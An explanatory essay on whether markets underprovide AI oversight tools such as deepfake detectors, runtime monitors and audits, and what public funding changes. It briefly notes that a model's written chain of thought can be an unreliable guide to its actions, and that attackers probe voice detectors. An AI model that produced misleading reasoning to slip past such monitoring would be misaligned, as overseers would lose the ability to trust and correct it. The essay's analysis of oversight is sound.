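# Do markets underprovide tools for overseeing AI, and does public funding change that?

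## What oversight tools are, who pays for them, and what "too few" means

AI oversight tools help people learn what an AI system has produced, is doing or is likely to do. A detector tests whether AI made or altered a piece of text, sound, image or video. A monitor tracks a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions while it runs. An audit checks a system or its developer against stated criteria, and is independent if an organization separate from the developer carries it out. Private companies sell many of these tools, AI developers make others for their own use, and governments pay for some.

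Economists and policy researchers disagree about whether the market alone supplies enough tools for overseeing AI. The worry is that much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. A bank that detects a cloned voice protects its customer and perhaps other banks, which pay nothing for that protection. If buyers count only their own gains, they may buy too few tools, and sellers may then develop too few. Public money could fill the gap, but it could also pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

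### Who builds, who pays and who benefits

Many banks identify telephone customers partly by voice. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, warned that criminals can now synthesise a customer's speech, including tone and phrasing, from a short recording. Such AI-made imitations of real people are called deepfakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI has "fully defeated" voiceprint checks, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

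A voice detector analyses the audio during a call for signs that software generated it. Specialist firms, such as Reality Defender in New York, build these detectors, and banks pay for them. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender dials in on voice deepfake fraud in banking* relays the company's own case study, in which one of the world's largest financial institutions uses its tools in call centres to protect wealthy clients. The bank and those clients benefit first. Barr pointed out that deepfake fraud also erodes trust in communications and institutions generally, so people with no account at the bank benefit a little too. Other banks may benefit more. Qasim, in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, describes how a provision of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share customer and transaction data without civil liability. They pool signs of deepfake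 fraud and use them to update their detection models.

In a typical case, a company monitors its AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, such as answering customers' emails and issuing refunds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Filters screen the system's inputs and outputs. Other monitors read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Filters need extra computing power, and the written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what the model is doing.

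The model's developer, an outside vendor or the company's own engineers may build the monitor. The company that runs the agent pays the fees, the computing bills and the wages of staff who read the alerts. It also keeps most of the benefit if the agent's most likely mistake is refunding the wrong people, but much less if that mistake is leaking customers' records. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the second situation to dominate, because firms that deploy unchecked agents save money immediately while society bears much of the eventual damage. They base this on a theoretical model and do not measure the damage.

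The benefits of an audit spread furthest. An outside body might test a new model before its developer releases it. The testers give the model tasks related to a feared misuse, such as a cyberattack, and compare its performance with a threshold. They may write the tasks themselves or use a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. The developer, a government or a charity may pay for the audit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists researchers, regulators, businesses choosing between products, and the public among those who benefit from good benchmarks.

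The developer gets an early warning and something to show its customers. It pays the tester's fee and, as Bengio and colleagues note, can also lose sales to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing. They report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most of the people those safeguards protect will never buy anything from the developers.

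### The economic terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good has two properties. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily exclude people who do not pay. National defence is the usual example. A film in a cinema has the first property until the seats run out, but the cinema can turn away people who do not pay, so economists call it a club good. "Public" describes the good rather than its supplier, so a private firm can produce a public good and a government can sell a private one.

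*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI safety as a whole is a global public good. Individual tools differ in how closely they fit that description. A vendor can supply its voice detector to another bank at little extra cost, but it can also cut off a bank that stops paying, so the detector is closer to a club good. An auditor's time is an ordinary scarce resource, because a week spent on one model can't be spent on another. The auditor's findings are fully a public good once they are published.

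These categories also change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were a public good until broadcasters acquired the means to shut out listeners who had not paid. A leak or free release could do the reverse for a detector, making it available to people who had not paid. But Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, report that some attackers use generative AI to test or bypass voice-detection systems. A detector that anyone can download gives attackers something to practise on, so wide use might make it less valuable to everyone.

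An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Externalities can be harmful, like factory smoke, or helpful, like a honey producer's bees pollinating a neighbour's orchard. A spillover is a helpful externality in which a product or piece of research benefits people who did not pay for it. Oversight tools can also have harmful side effects. For example, fraudsters whom one bank turns away may call another with weaker checks.

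Underprovision means that supplying or using one more unit would be worth more to society than it would cost. Suppose that checking one more call costs a bank 2 cents, saves the bank 1 cent in expected losses and saves everybody else 3 cents. The bank will leave the call unchecked, although the check would bring society 4 cents of benefit for 2 cents of cost. If the check saved the bank 2.5 cents instead, the bank would run it for its own sake, and the 3 cents that go to others would cause no shortage. A spillover leads to underprovision only when the buyer's own gain is less than the cost and the total gain is more than the cost.

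Public goods add the problem of free riding, since each beneficiary can wait for another to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who each value a radio station at 100 when it costs 150 to build. The station is worth building because their combined value is 200, but each does best if the other pays, so a purely self-interested pair builds nothing. People contribute more than that in laboratory versions of the problem, typically between 40% and 60% of the best total for the group, though contributions fall as the game goes on.

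Additionality is the work that nobody would have done without public money. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, contrasts this with "deadweight", outcomes that would have come about anyway. A grant to a detector company that only replaces money the company had already set aside for the same research is all deadweight, even if the detector is good.

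Public spending crowds out private spending when it leads private funders to spend less on the same kind of work, and crowds it in when it leads them to spend more. If a government puts $100 into detector research and companies respond by cutting their own research by $15, total spending rises by $85. Studies of American public radio found an effect of about this size, with each government dollar displacing 12 to 19 cents of private contributions. But radio donors are a poor guide to how technology companies set their research budgets, and a company might spend more once a public project has shown that an idea works.

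### Why a small market proves little

Low sales are weak evidence of underprovision, because buyers may have good reasons not to buy, such as the tool working badly. Goldstein and Sattar say that many voice detectors do well in the laboratory but lose accuracy on real telephone lines, which have background noise and compressed sound. Both work for a fraud-intelligence company, so they have no obvious motive to understate how well detectors work.

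Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Goldstein and Sattar cite data from around 2024 in which roughly one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. If we generously assume that all of those calls used synthetic voices, a detector that caught every one but wrongly flagged 1% of genuine callers would catch 100 impostors in 75,000 calls and raise 749 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in eight would be real, and the bank would annoy several hundred customers, so a bank that declines to buy the detector is not necessarily making a mistake.

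Or the need may be small, at least so far. Goldstein and Sattar report that many institutions still regard voice deepfakes as an emerging threat. Qasim, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cites FBI figures showing that Americans lost $893 million to AI-driven scams in 2025, under 5% of the more than $20 billion lost to cybercrime. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only victims who recognised the AI and reported it, but a bank could still sensibly spend on other kinds of cybercrime first.

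These explanations don't prove that the market provides enough, either. A detector may fail on noisy lines because nobody paid for the research that would fix it. A bank may see little need for one because it counts its own losses and ignores its customers'. A buyer who can't tell a good detector from a bad one may buy neither, a problem of imperfect information, which the UK government lists as a market failure. Sales figures alone can't show underprovision, because that requires comparing what more of the tool would cost with what it would be worth to everyone.

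"Too few" can mean that nobody builds a tool at all. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that hard, up-to-date tests of AI models are at risk of this, because their makers capture only part of the value and must keep renewing the tests as models improve. This kind of shortage is the hardest to establish, since there is no product to examine and money may not be the obstacle. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from an input to its output. A dependable tool for explaining models would be valuable, but nobody sells one, partly because nobody yet knows how to make one.

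In other cases the tool exists, but some who need it cannot afford it. Smaller banks depend on outside companies, known as core service providers, for many of their computer systems. *Fed's Barr*, in American Banker, quotes Barr asking these companies to "bring down the cost of that cyber defense" so that smaller institutions can afford it. Installing a detector and training staff to use it take real resources, so a high price is not necessarily a sign of waste. Value is lost when a vendor could serve one more bank for less than the service is worth, but the price keeps that bank from buying it.

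Finally, a tool may exist and go unused, even when it is free. OpenAI developed a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would have marked its models' writing, but did not release it. The obstacle in such cases is the motives of whoever controls the tool or would have to switch it on, and a subsidy for inventing better tools would not change those motives.

### What governments can do

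A government that wants more oversight tools can give research grants, offer prizes, buy tools, provide them free, supply test data and standards, or impose legal duties that make others buy them. It can also choose not to intervene. The UK government tells its officials that public action is not always necessary or desirable, and that they should explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the result themselves.

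Grants and prizes suit tools that nobody has built. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives the standard case for grants: basic research is expensive at the start and much of its benefit goes to others, so private funders are reluctant to support it. A grant pays for work even if it fails, so the government bears the risk. Because a prize pays only for results, competitors bear that risk themselves, which may deter small teams that cannot afford to lose. Governments also run challenges to get people to work together on a problem. Goldstein and Sattar cite the British Home Office's Deepfake Detection Challenge as an example of collaboration between government, academia and the private sector.

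Purchases and free tools affect price more directly. When a public agency buys a detector for its own use, the seller gains revenue and a reference customer, but a small bank benefits only if the price then falls. A free public tool removes the price, but it may also crowd out private sellers by taking their paying customers. Publication carries other risks. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures involve advancing AI capabilities, so sharing the safety work can conflict with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

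Test data and standards help buyers judge products. Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund certified datasets, standard testing software, open formats for audits and registries of failures in practice. Without these, they argue, each firm keeps its record of failures private and other firms repeat the errors. They would also subsidise independent auditors to keep testing widely used systems. Some such measures cost the state very little; the American banks that pool their signs of fraud, for example, needed legal protection more than a grant.

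Legal duties can get an unused tool used by giving the people who could use it a reason to. The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models, California requires transparency about developers' safety frameworks, and South Korea has passed rules for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to say in detail what effect these laws would have, and found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. A government can also make developers liable for harm or require them to insure against it, which gives insurers a reason to want developers monitored.

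Legal requirements to oversee AI don't use public money, but someone still has to pay for the oversight. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that audits and fines raise safety spending without public funds but reduce the profits from adopting AI, and so might slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but taxpayers fund them. Barr's concern for small banks also applies here. He asked that new rules be "right-sized for the risk", since banks that could already afford a detector can most easily meet a requirement to buy one.

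## Economic arguments for and against a shortage

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should have. Someone buying bread stops when one more loaf is worth only what it costs. But everybody uses the same unit of a public good at once, so their gains add up. Under Samuelson's condition, society should keep adding to the good until the sum of all users' marginal benefits (what each would gain from a little more) equals its marginal cost.

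Suppose one extra percentage point of accuracy in a deepfake detector is worth £500 to each of 100 banks and £200 to each of 100 newsrooms. Together they gain £70,000. The improvement is worth making if it costs less than that, even though no single user would pay more than £500 for it.

### One detector, two kinds of customer

A similar calculation shows whether the detector is worth building. Suppose it costs £500,000 to develop and almost nothing to supply to one more customer. Each of the 100 banks values it at £15,000 and each of the 100 newsrooms at £2,000, so its total value to them is £1.7 million.

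A private company would build the detector. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it will charge £15,000, sell only to the banks and take in £1.5 million. A price of £2,000 would bring in the newsrooms too, but 200 sales at that price would raise only £400,000, less than the detector cost to develop. The newsrooms therefore miss out on £200,000 worth of protection that the company could have given them at almost no extra cost. The detector is also less accurate than it could be, because with only banks as customers the company can recover just £50,000 for that extra point of accuracy, so it won't spend £60,000 on it.

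The seller could fix this itself by charging newsrooms less, as software firms routinely do. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* describes products sold in free, subscription and "Gold" versions, which are often the same program with some features switched off. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, consider such pricing economically efficient, although customers increasingly resent it. A company that charged banks £15,000 and newsrooms £2,000 would serve both and earn more without government help, as long as it could stop banks from buying the newsroom version.

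Suppose a tool that traces edits to news photographs costs £500,000 to build, and only newsrooms can use it. Each of 100 newsrooms values it at £2,000, and their readers, who would otherwise believe some faked pictures, gain £8,000 per newsroom. The tool is worth £1 million, twice its cost, but newsrooms would pay at most £200,000 for it, so nobody builds it. Clever pricing can't fix this, because the rest of the value goes to readers, who never deal with the seller.

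A £300,000 grant would close the gap and leave society £500,000 better off. This assumes that readers gain £8,000 per newsroom, a figure no market reveals. If they gained £3,000, the tool would only just be worth its cost, and at £2,000 the company would be right not to make it. Asking people what they would gain doesn't settle the matter either, because they have a reason to understate it if they expect a bill and to exaggerate it if they expect somebody else to pay.

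### Research that rivals can copy

The American economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that markets will spend too little on research. A finding can be expensive to make and very cheap to copy. For example, a laboratory might spend two years discovering that cloned voices get the rhythm of breathing slightly wrong. Once its detector is on sale, rivals can study it and build their own. The laboratory could patent the discovery or keep it secret, but then people who could have used it at no extra cost would go without.

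The idea is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge its worth before hearing it and has no need to pay afterward. Research is risky too, and firms can't easily insure against failure because an insured researcher has less reason to try hard. Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, whose results are mostly used in further research rather than in products.

Competition can also push firms toward too much research. Part of what a firm earns from a better detector comes from customers it takes from rivals, which benefits the firm but not society, and several firms may each pay to make the same discovery. So Arrow's argument is a good reason to look for a shortage, especially in basic research, but finding out how much research a subsidy adds requires data.

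### Defences that several organisations share

Some protection depends on the efforts of many organisations at once. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this by letting each party choose how much effort to make. A party that values a working system at v, and pays c for each unit of its own effort x, gets

P × v − c × x

where P is the chance that the system works. Varian then compares three ways in which P could depend on the parties' efforts.

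In the total-effort case, P depends on the sum of everyone's effort, roughly as in a pool of fraud warnings to which several banks contribute. Suppose ten banks share a defence that fails with probability e^(−X), where X is the total units of effort. Each unit costs £1 million, and a failure costs each bank £10 million. A bank acting for itself stops at 2.3 units, when the chance of failure is down to 10%, because further effort would cost it more than it saves. Once one bank has supplied those units, the other nine have no reason to add any. If the banks acted together, they would apply Samuelson's condition and cut the chance of failure to 1%, spending another £2.3 million to save £9 million in expected losses.

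With a hundred banks, the ideal chance of failure would be 0.1%, but banks acting separately would still stop reducing it at 10%. If the banks differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another could do it more cheaply.

A government that adds its own effort to this pool may not increase the total. If it supplies one unit, the bank that was doing the work supplies 1.3 instead of 2.3, and the total stays the same. Public money raises the total only if it exceeds everything the banks would have done, or if it changes what the next unit costs them. A government that paid half the cost of every unit would reduce the chance of failure to 5%. In Varian's model, matched funding therefore works better than a fixed contribution. The bank cuts back by the full amount of the government's contribution because of the model's simple assumptions, and real organisations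 may cut back less.

In the weakest-link case, P depends on whoever makes the least effort. If fraudsters can steal from a shared payment system through any bank, they will target the bank with the poorest checks. Nobody gains by doing more than the laxest member, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for all. Funding therefore helps only if it goes to the weakest bank, where it protects everyone, which gives some support to Barr's concern about small banks.

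But if all the banks have the same costs and the same amount at stake, the best outcome they can reach separately is also the best for society, so there is no case for a subsidy. They may still settle at a lower level of effort because each expects the others to do little. A legal standard of care can help by giving them a common level to expect. Varian also finds that, when costs differ, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

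In the best-shot case, only the greatest single effort counts. A dependable method for explaining how a model reaches its answers might fit this case, because a worse method adds little once one team has a dependable one. Again, one party does the work and the rest wait for it. A funder should then back one very capable team rather than spread the money over many small ones, if it can identify that team. A prize removes the need to guess, but leads to some duplicated work.

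Many real systems mix these cases. Anderson and Moore suggest that software security depends on the most careless programmer when people write the code, but on everyone's combined effort when they test it. They conclude that software companies should employ more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

Varian also adds an attacker who spends effort to make the system fail. If effort is a small burden for the defender relative to what is at stake, and a larger one for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the ratios are reversed, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. For deepfake detection, a subsidy large enough to make attackers give up could be worth a great deal, while one that falls a little short could only make the contest more expensive.

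### How much one company should spend

Even a company that bears every loss itself should not pay for perfect protection. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built what became the standard model of this choice. A breach would cost the company L. With its present defences the chance of a breach is v, and if it spends a further z, the chance falls to S(z, v). Its expected gain is

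[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and it should keep spending until another pound cuts its expected loss by exactly a pound. As Moore, in *Managing Security Investment Part III*, explains, the model covers a single period and treats the size of the loss as fixed. It also assumes that each extra pound does less than the one before.

For two broad families of the function S, the company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss (the exact ceiling is 1/e). Other shapes of S can break that ceiling, so it is a guide rather than a law. One of the two families is

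S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how well spending works. Let β be 1, and let the first £100,000 of spending halve the chance of a breach. A company with a 40% chance of losing £1 million has an expected loss of £400,000. It should spend £100,000 and accept the remaining 20% chance, because a second £100,000 would save it only another £67,000.

Now suppose the same breach would also cost the company's customers £3 million, which they can't recover. The company still spends £100,000, but to account for everyone's losses it should spend £300,000, which would bring the chance of a breach down to 10%. The White House Council of Economic Advisers made the same point about American business in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warning of "rational underinvestment in cybersecurity". Varian gives the example, which Anderson repeats, that people who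 would happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect themselves would hardly pay $1 to stop others from using their computers to attack Amazon.

A company that spends a small fraction of what it stands to lose may therefore be acting sensibly while still spending much less than would be best for everyone. Gordon and Loeb also found that a company can do better by protecting moderately vulnerable systems than very vulnerable ones, which may cost too much to defend. That is reasonable for the company but bad for anyone who relies on a shared system in which that company is the weakest link.

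### Products that buyers can't judge

A market can fail even when buyers would keep the whole benefit of a product, if they can't judge its quality. George Akerlof showed this in 1970 with used cars, and Anderson applies the argument to security products. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000 and only lemons are sold.

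The same could happen with voice detectors. One company spends heavily to make its detector work on noisy telephone lines, and another spends the money on advertising. If a bank can't tell the two products apart, it won't pay extra for the better one, and the first company eventually cuts its research or leaves the market. A grant towards a better detector does little to help, because customers still can't see that it is better, but public test data might help more.

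Anderson and Moore add that software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are. In Akerlof's model, only the buyers lack information about quality. An honest company with a good detector may be unable to confirm that the detector is good, let alone prove it to a bank.

Certificates are the usual remedy, but they work badly if the seller chooses the examiner. Under the old "Orange Book" scheme, the American government itself evaluated products it intended to rely on. Under the later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and can choose a lenient one. Anderson says the Common Criteria approach was unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Disputed cases are bound to look worse than average, but Anderson and Moore cite broader evidence from Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites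 were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor.

### The case that companies will do it anyway

Most of these arguments assume that whoever pays for safety keeps too little of the benefit. That may be wrong for the everyday failures of AI products. A company whose chatbot insults customers or promises them refunds they aren't owed loses money and customers right away, so it has a strong reason to buy a monitor. The firm that supplies the underlying model sells to thousands of such companies, and can charge them more if the model causes fewer problems. Both may gain enough to pay for oversight themselves, even if others also benefit.

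Some security tools have spread because each organisation that installed them benefited at once, without waiting for others to do the same. Anderson and Moore cite SSH and IPsec, two methods of protecting data as it travels between computers, which gave each organisation safer connections between its own machines. Similarly, companies first bought fax machines to link their own offices. Tools that are useful only once many others have them do worse, because everyone waits. When Anderson and Moore wrote, for example, more secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems existed but had not been widely adopted.

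Security can be better when the party that controls a system bears the losses. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. According to Anderson, they suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where customers had to prove their case. The American banks also spent less on security.

In October 2026 Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, turned this reasoning into a formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee. Next the agencies decide how much safety training to add with their own data, and finally they compete for customers.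 Only the agencies lose money when a chatbot does something like give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency's cost for each sale, before it pays for using the model, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data that the provider uses and k is the amount that the agency adds. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the penalty for imperfect training. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, the provider's general data does less for an agency than the agency's own. The accident term has the same mathematical form as the Gordon and Loeb function above.

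In Tsoy's model, the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes are a gain for the agency but largely cancel out across the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas put the effective safety data behind each chatbot 53% above the level that would be best for industry profit. This figure assumes that the agencies do at least some training of their own.

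This looks like too much safety when measured by industry profit, which leaves out customers. Once we count what customers gain from lower prices, the same five agencies fall about 3% short of the best level, and eight would exceed it. This wider measure still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the true shortfall could be larger.

The provider is more likely to do too little. Its training improves every agency's chatbot, so its return grows with the number of agencies, and in a big enough market it may do so much that the agencies do none. But it collects that return only through fees negotiated after it has spent the money, and the agencies keep part of the gain. If both sides bargain equally well and the agencies pay by subscription, the provider gets half of the gain. In that case, if ρ is 0.5 and the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider supplies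 only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each negotiates on its own.

In this economic model, subsidies can easily fail to improve safety. As long as the agencies do some training themselves, they cut it back whenever the provider does more, and each chatbot ends up as safe as before. A subsidy to the provider then changes only who does the training and what it costs, while a subsidy to the agencies makes the chatbots safer. If the agencies do no training, only a subsidy to the provider makes the chatbots safer. A minimum standard for the finished chatbot raises safety if it is higher than the level the agencies would have chosen. A standard for the provider's AI model raises safety only if it requires the model to be safer than that level even without the agencies' training.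 If either standard is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market.

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that the agencies are all alike. More importantly, he excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as safety data grows. His model supports the commercial case for a chatbot whose mistakes might embarrass a travel agency, but it doesn't apply to an AI system that helps somebody make a weapon, because most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders.

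### What rivalry does when the stakes are higher

Competition may reduce safety if being first is very valuable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". When more firms compete, more of the industry's resources go into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

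When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. This would also explain why the heads of some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can also make AGI safer when there are few firms. The authors also see a role for public money, since a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private rivals to be more careful.

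*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that each choose between launching a model now and testing it first. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it catches an unsafe one only some of the time. Launching reveals whether a model is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that launches a safe model early keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later. Competition for that advantage alone can lead both firms to launch too soon and leave the test unused, even if it is perfect and they would jointly earn more by using it.

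Too few firms may also launch. If the two AI models are likely to share the same flaws and the test is poor, each firm may prefer to let the other launch first and learn from what happens. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't describe this excess caution, probably because doom is permanent in their model. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a bad launch does damage for only one period and gives the rival free information. Which model fits better therefore depends on whether people could survive the failure and learn from it. Choi and colleagues consider only two firms, so their results don't show whether a third would make the problem worse.

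In their simplest case, a single firm has no rivals and gives equal weight to the present and the future. A test that catches fewer than half of unsafe models then has no effect on the firm's decision to launch. Paying to improve such a test from 20% to 40% would therefore not change the decision, while going from 40% to 60% could. They also conclude that the firm should be liable for less than the full harm, because it doesn't collect the full benefit either.

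Other theorists doubt that rivalry has to end badly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), adding a laboratory leads each one to take into account a smaller share of the danger it creates, but does not necessarily speed up research. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in the calibrated examples, which run from one to five. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a strategy in which two evenly matched firms race while their systems are below a safety threshold, then advance only as fast as safety improves. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that a race to very low levels of safety is unlikely because every laboratory would prefer some alternative, such as an enforceable agreement to publish safety research.

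The commercial view's best reply to the race models is probably that the leading developers are few, each would suffer in a disaster, and each can gain by making a believable promise to slow down, since its rivals should then slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept that last point. But such a promise is hard to believe when rivals can't easily check how much a company spends on safety or how carefully it tests. Monitors and audits might make these promises credible, but a developer that pays for them shares the benefit with everyone else.

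### How much would be enough

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much society should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In his baseline, a one-off 1% risk arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

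The result depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, but he has no data for this figure and treats it as very uncertain. He ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other main assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1% across the simulations. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

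His rule of thumb for when to spend nothing shows why. It multiplies the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best budget is zero. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending worked only a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6, and the best budget would drop from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

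The simulations treat every level of effectiveness from 0 to 99% as equally likely, which is somewhat optimistic for a field where researchers often don't know what would work. Jones concludes that society is very likely underinvesting, and Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Neither argument depends on concern for distant generations. But Jones's estimate covers all ways of reducing the risk and doesn't show what share should go to detectors, monitors or audits.

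Even a government that accepts Jones's figures has a reason to spend too little, because a lower risk of global catastrophe protects people in every country, including those whose governments paid nothing. This is the main argument for calling AI safety a global public good, an idea that Blomquist and colleagues examine. By Jones's rule of thumb, the free riding could be severe. Suppose that eliminating half of the removable risk takes a year of the whole world's output. A country with a tenth of that output, acting alone and counting only its own citizens, would score 0.3 instead of 3 and would spend nothing. Every other country of its size would do the same, although together they should be spending a great deal.

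The label suits some kinds of AI safety better than others. A monitor that stops a company's agent from issuing wrong refunds does little for people abroad. Published research on how to test models can help everyone, and since it is often a best-shot problem, one rich country might find it worth funding alone. Restraint among developers is closer to a weakest-link problem. Choi and colleagues note that governments may neglect risk management when they fear it will make them fall behind other countries, and a country that funds research on tests can't make developers elsewhere use them.

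## The trade in software flaws and the unpaid work of fixing them

People have bought and sold knowledge of software flaws for more than twenty years, so software security is a good place to test these arguments. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to read private files or take over a machine. Whoever finds one has valuable information, like a tester who discovers that an AI model will help someone build a weapon. The market pays some finders very well but has been much worse at paying the people who repair the flaws.

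### Selling a secret

Someone who finds a software flaw can report it to the company that makes the software and collect a bug bounty, a payment the company advertises in advance. The finder can instead sell it to a broker, who resells it to police forces and intelligence agencies that want to break into phones and computers. The company usually wants to fix the flaw, while the broker's customers want it left unfixed because a repair makes their purchase worthless.

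Arrow's point that ideas are hard to sell applies especially to software flaws. If a seller reveals that a program mishandles long file names, the buyer may be able to find the flaw without paying. In 2007 the American researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux flaw to a US government body for $50,000. He had no price list and relied on personal contacts to find a buyer. He was trying to sell another flaw, in PowerPoint, when Microsoft fixed it and the sale fell through.

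In a bounty programme, the finder describes the flaw before being paid and trusts the company to pay. Finders will soon stop reporting flaws to a company that cheats them. Brokers depend on their reputations too, and some pay in instalments that stop if the flaw is repaired, which discourages the seller from selling it to anyone else.

Brokers advertise higher prices than software companies do. In April 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered between $5 million and $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone, and up to $5 million for an Android phone. In October 2025 Apple raised its top award for comparable attacks to $2 million, with bonuses that could bring the total above $5 million. These are maximum prices for complete attacks, which usually combine several flaws, and they don't show what anyone was paid.

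An attacker can outbid a defender for a flaw even when the flaw does far more harm than the attacker gains. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a program with a flaw that would cost each of them £5,000, so fixing it is worth £5 million to them in total. The program's maker would lose only £50,000 in sales, while a criminal gang could steal £400,000, so the gang can pay eight times as much as the maker. The businesses could outbid the gang if they pooled their money, but each would rather let the others pay.

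A software maker doesn't have to match what a criminal gang would pay for a flaw, because many people who find flaws won't deal with criminals, and a bounty is legal and brings public credit. Earning a bounty also takes less work, because a company will often pay for a clear description of a flaw, while a broker wants an attack that works reliably. But selling to a broker can be legal too, so scruples and fear of prison are less likely to prevent those sales.

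Governments pay for better software security while their intelligence agencies buy flaws, so they partly work against themselves. *Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2012) describes a model in which two countries search for flaws and each decides whether to hoard what it finds or tell the software's maker. If neither country cares about the harm that unrepaired flaws do to society, both hoard, however skilled they are. As they give that harm more weight, the less skilled country switches to telling the maker.

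### Designs for a better market

Some early buyers were defenders. Anderson and Moore describe two firms, iDefense and TippingPoint, that bought flaws and told their own customers and the software's maker at the same time. The customers could then protect themselves before everyone else. But this gave the firms a reason to leak the flaws, because their service would be worth more if non-subscribers were harmed.

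Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang modelled this problem in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005). They compared a firm like iDefense with a public clearing house that pays finders nothing and warns everyone. The unregulated firm almost always left society worse off because it had an incentive to leak information about the flaws. Results improved when the firm couldn't leak or chose not to. A publicly funded body that paid finders and looked after everyone's interests always did better than the private firm. The result is theoretical, but it supports public funding because a private buyer profits by keeping warnings from some of the people who need them.

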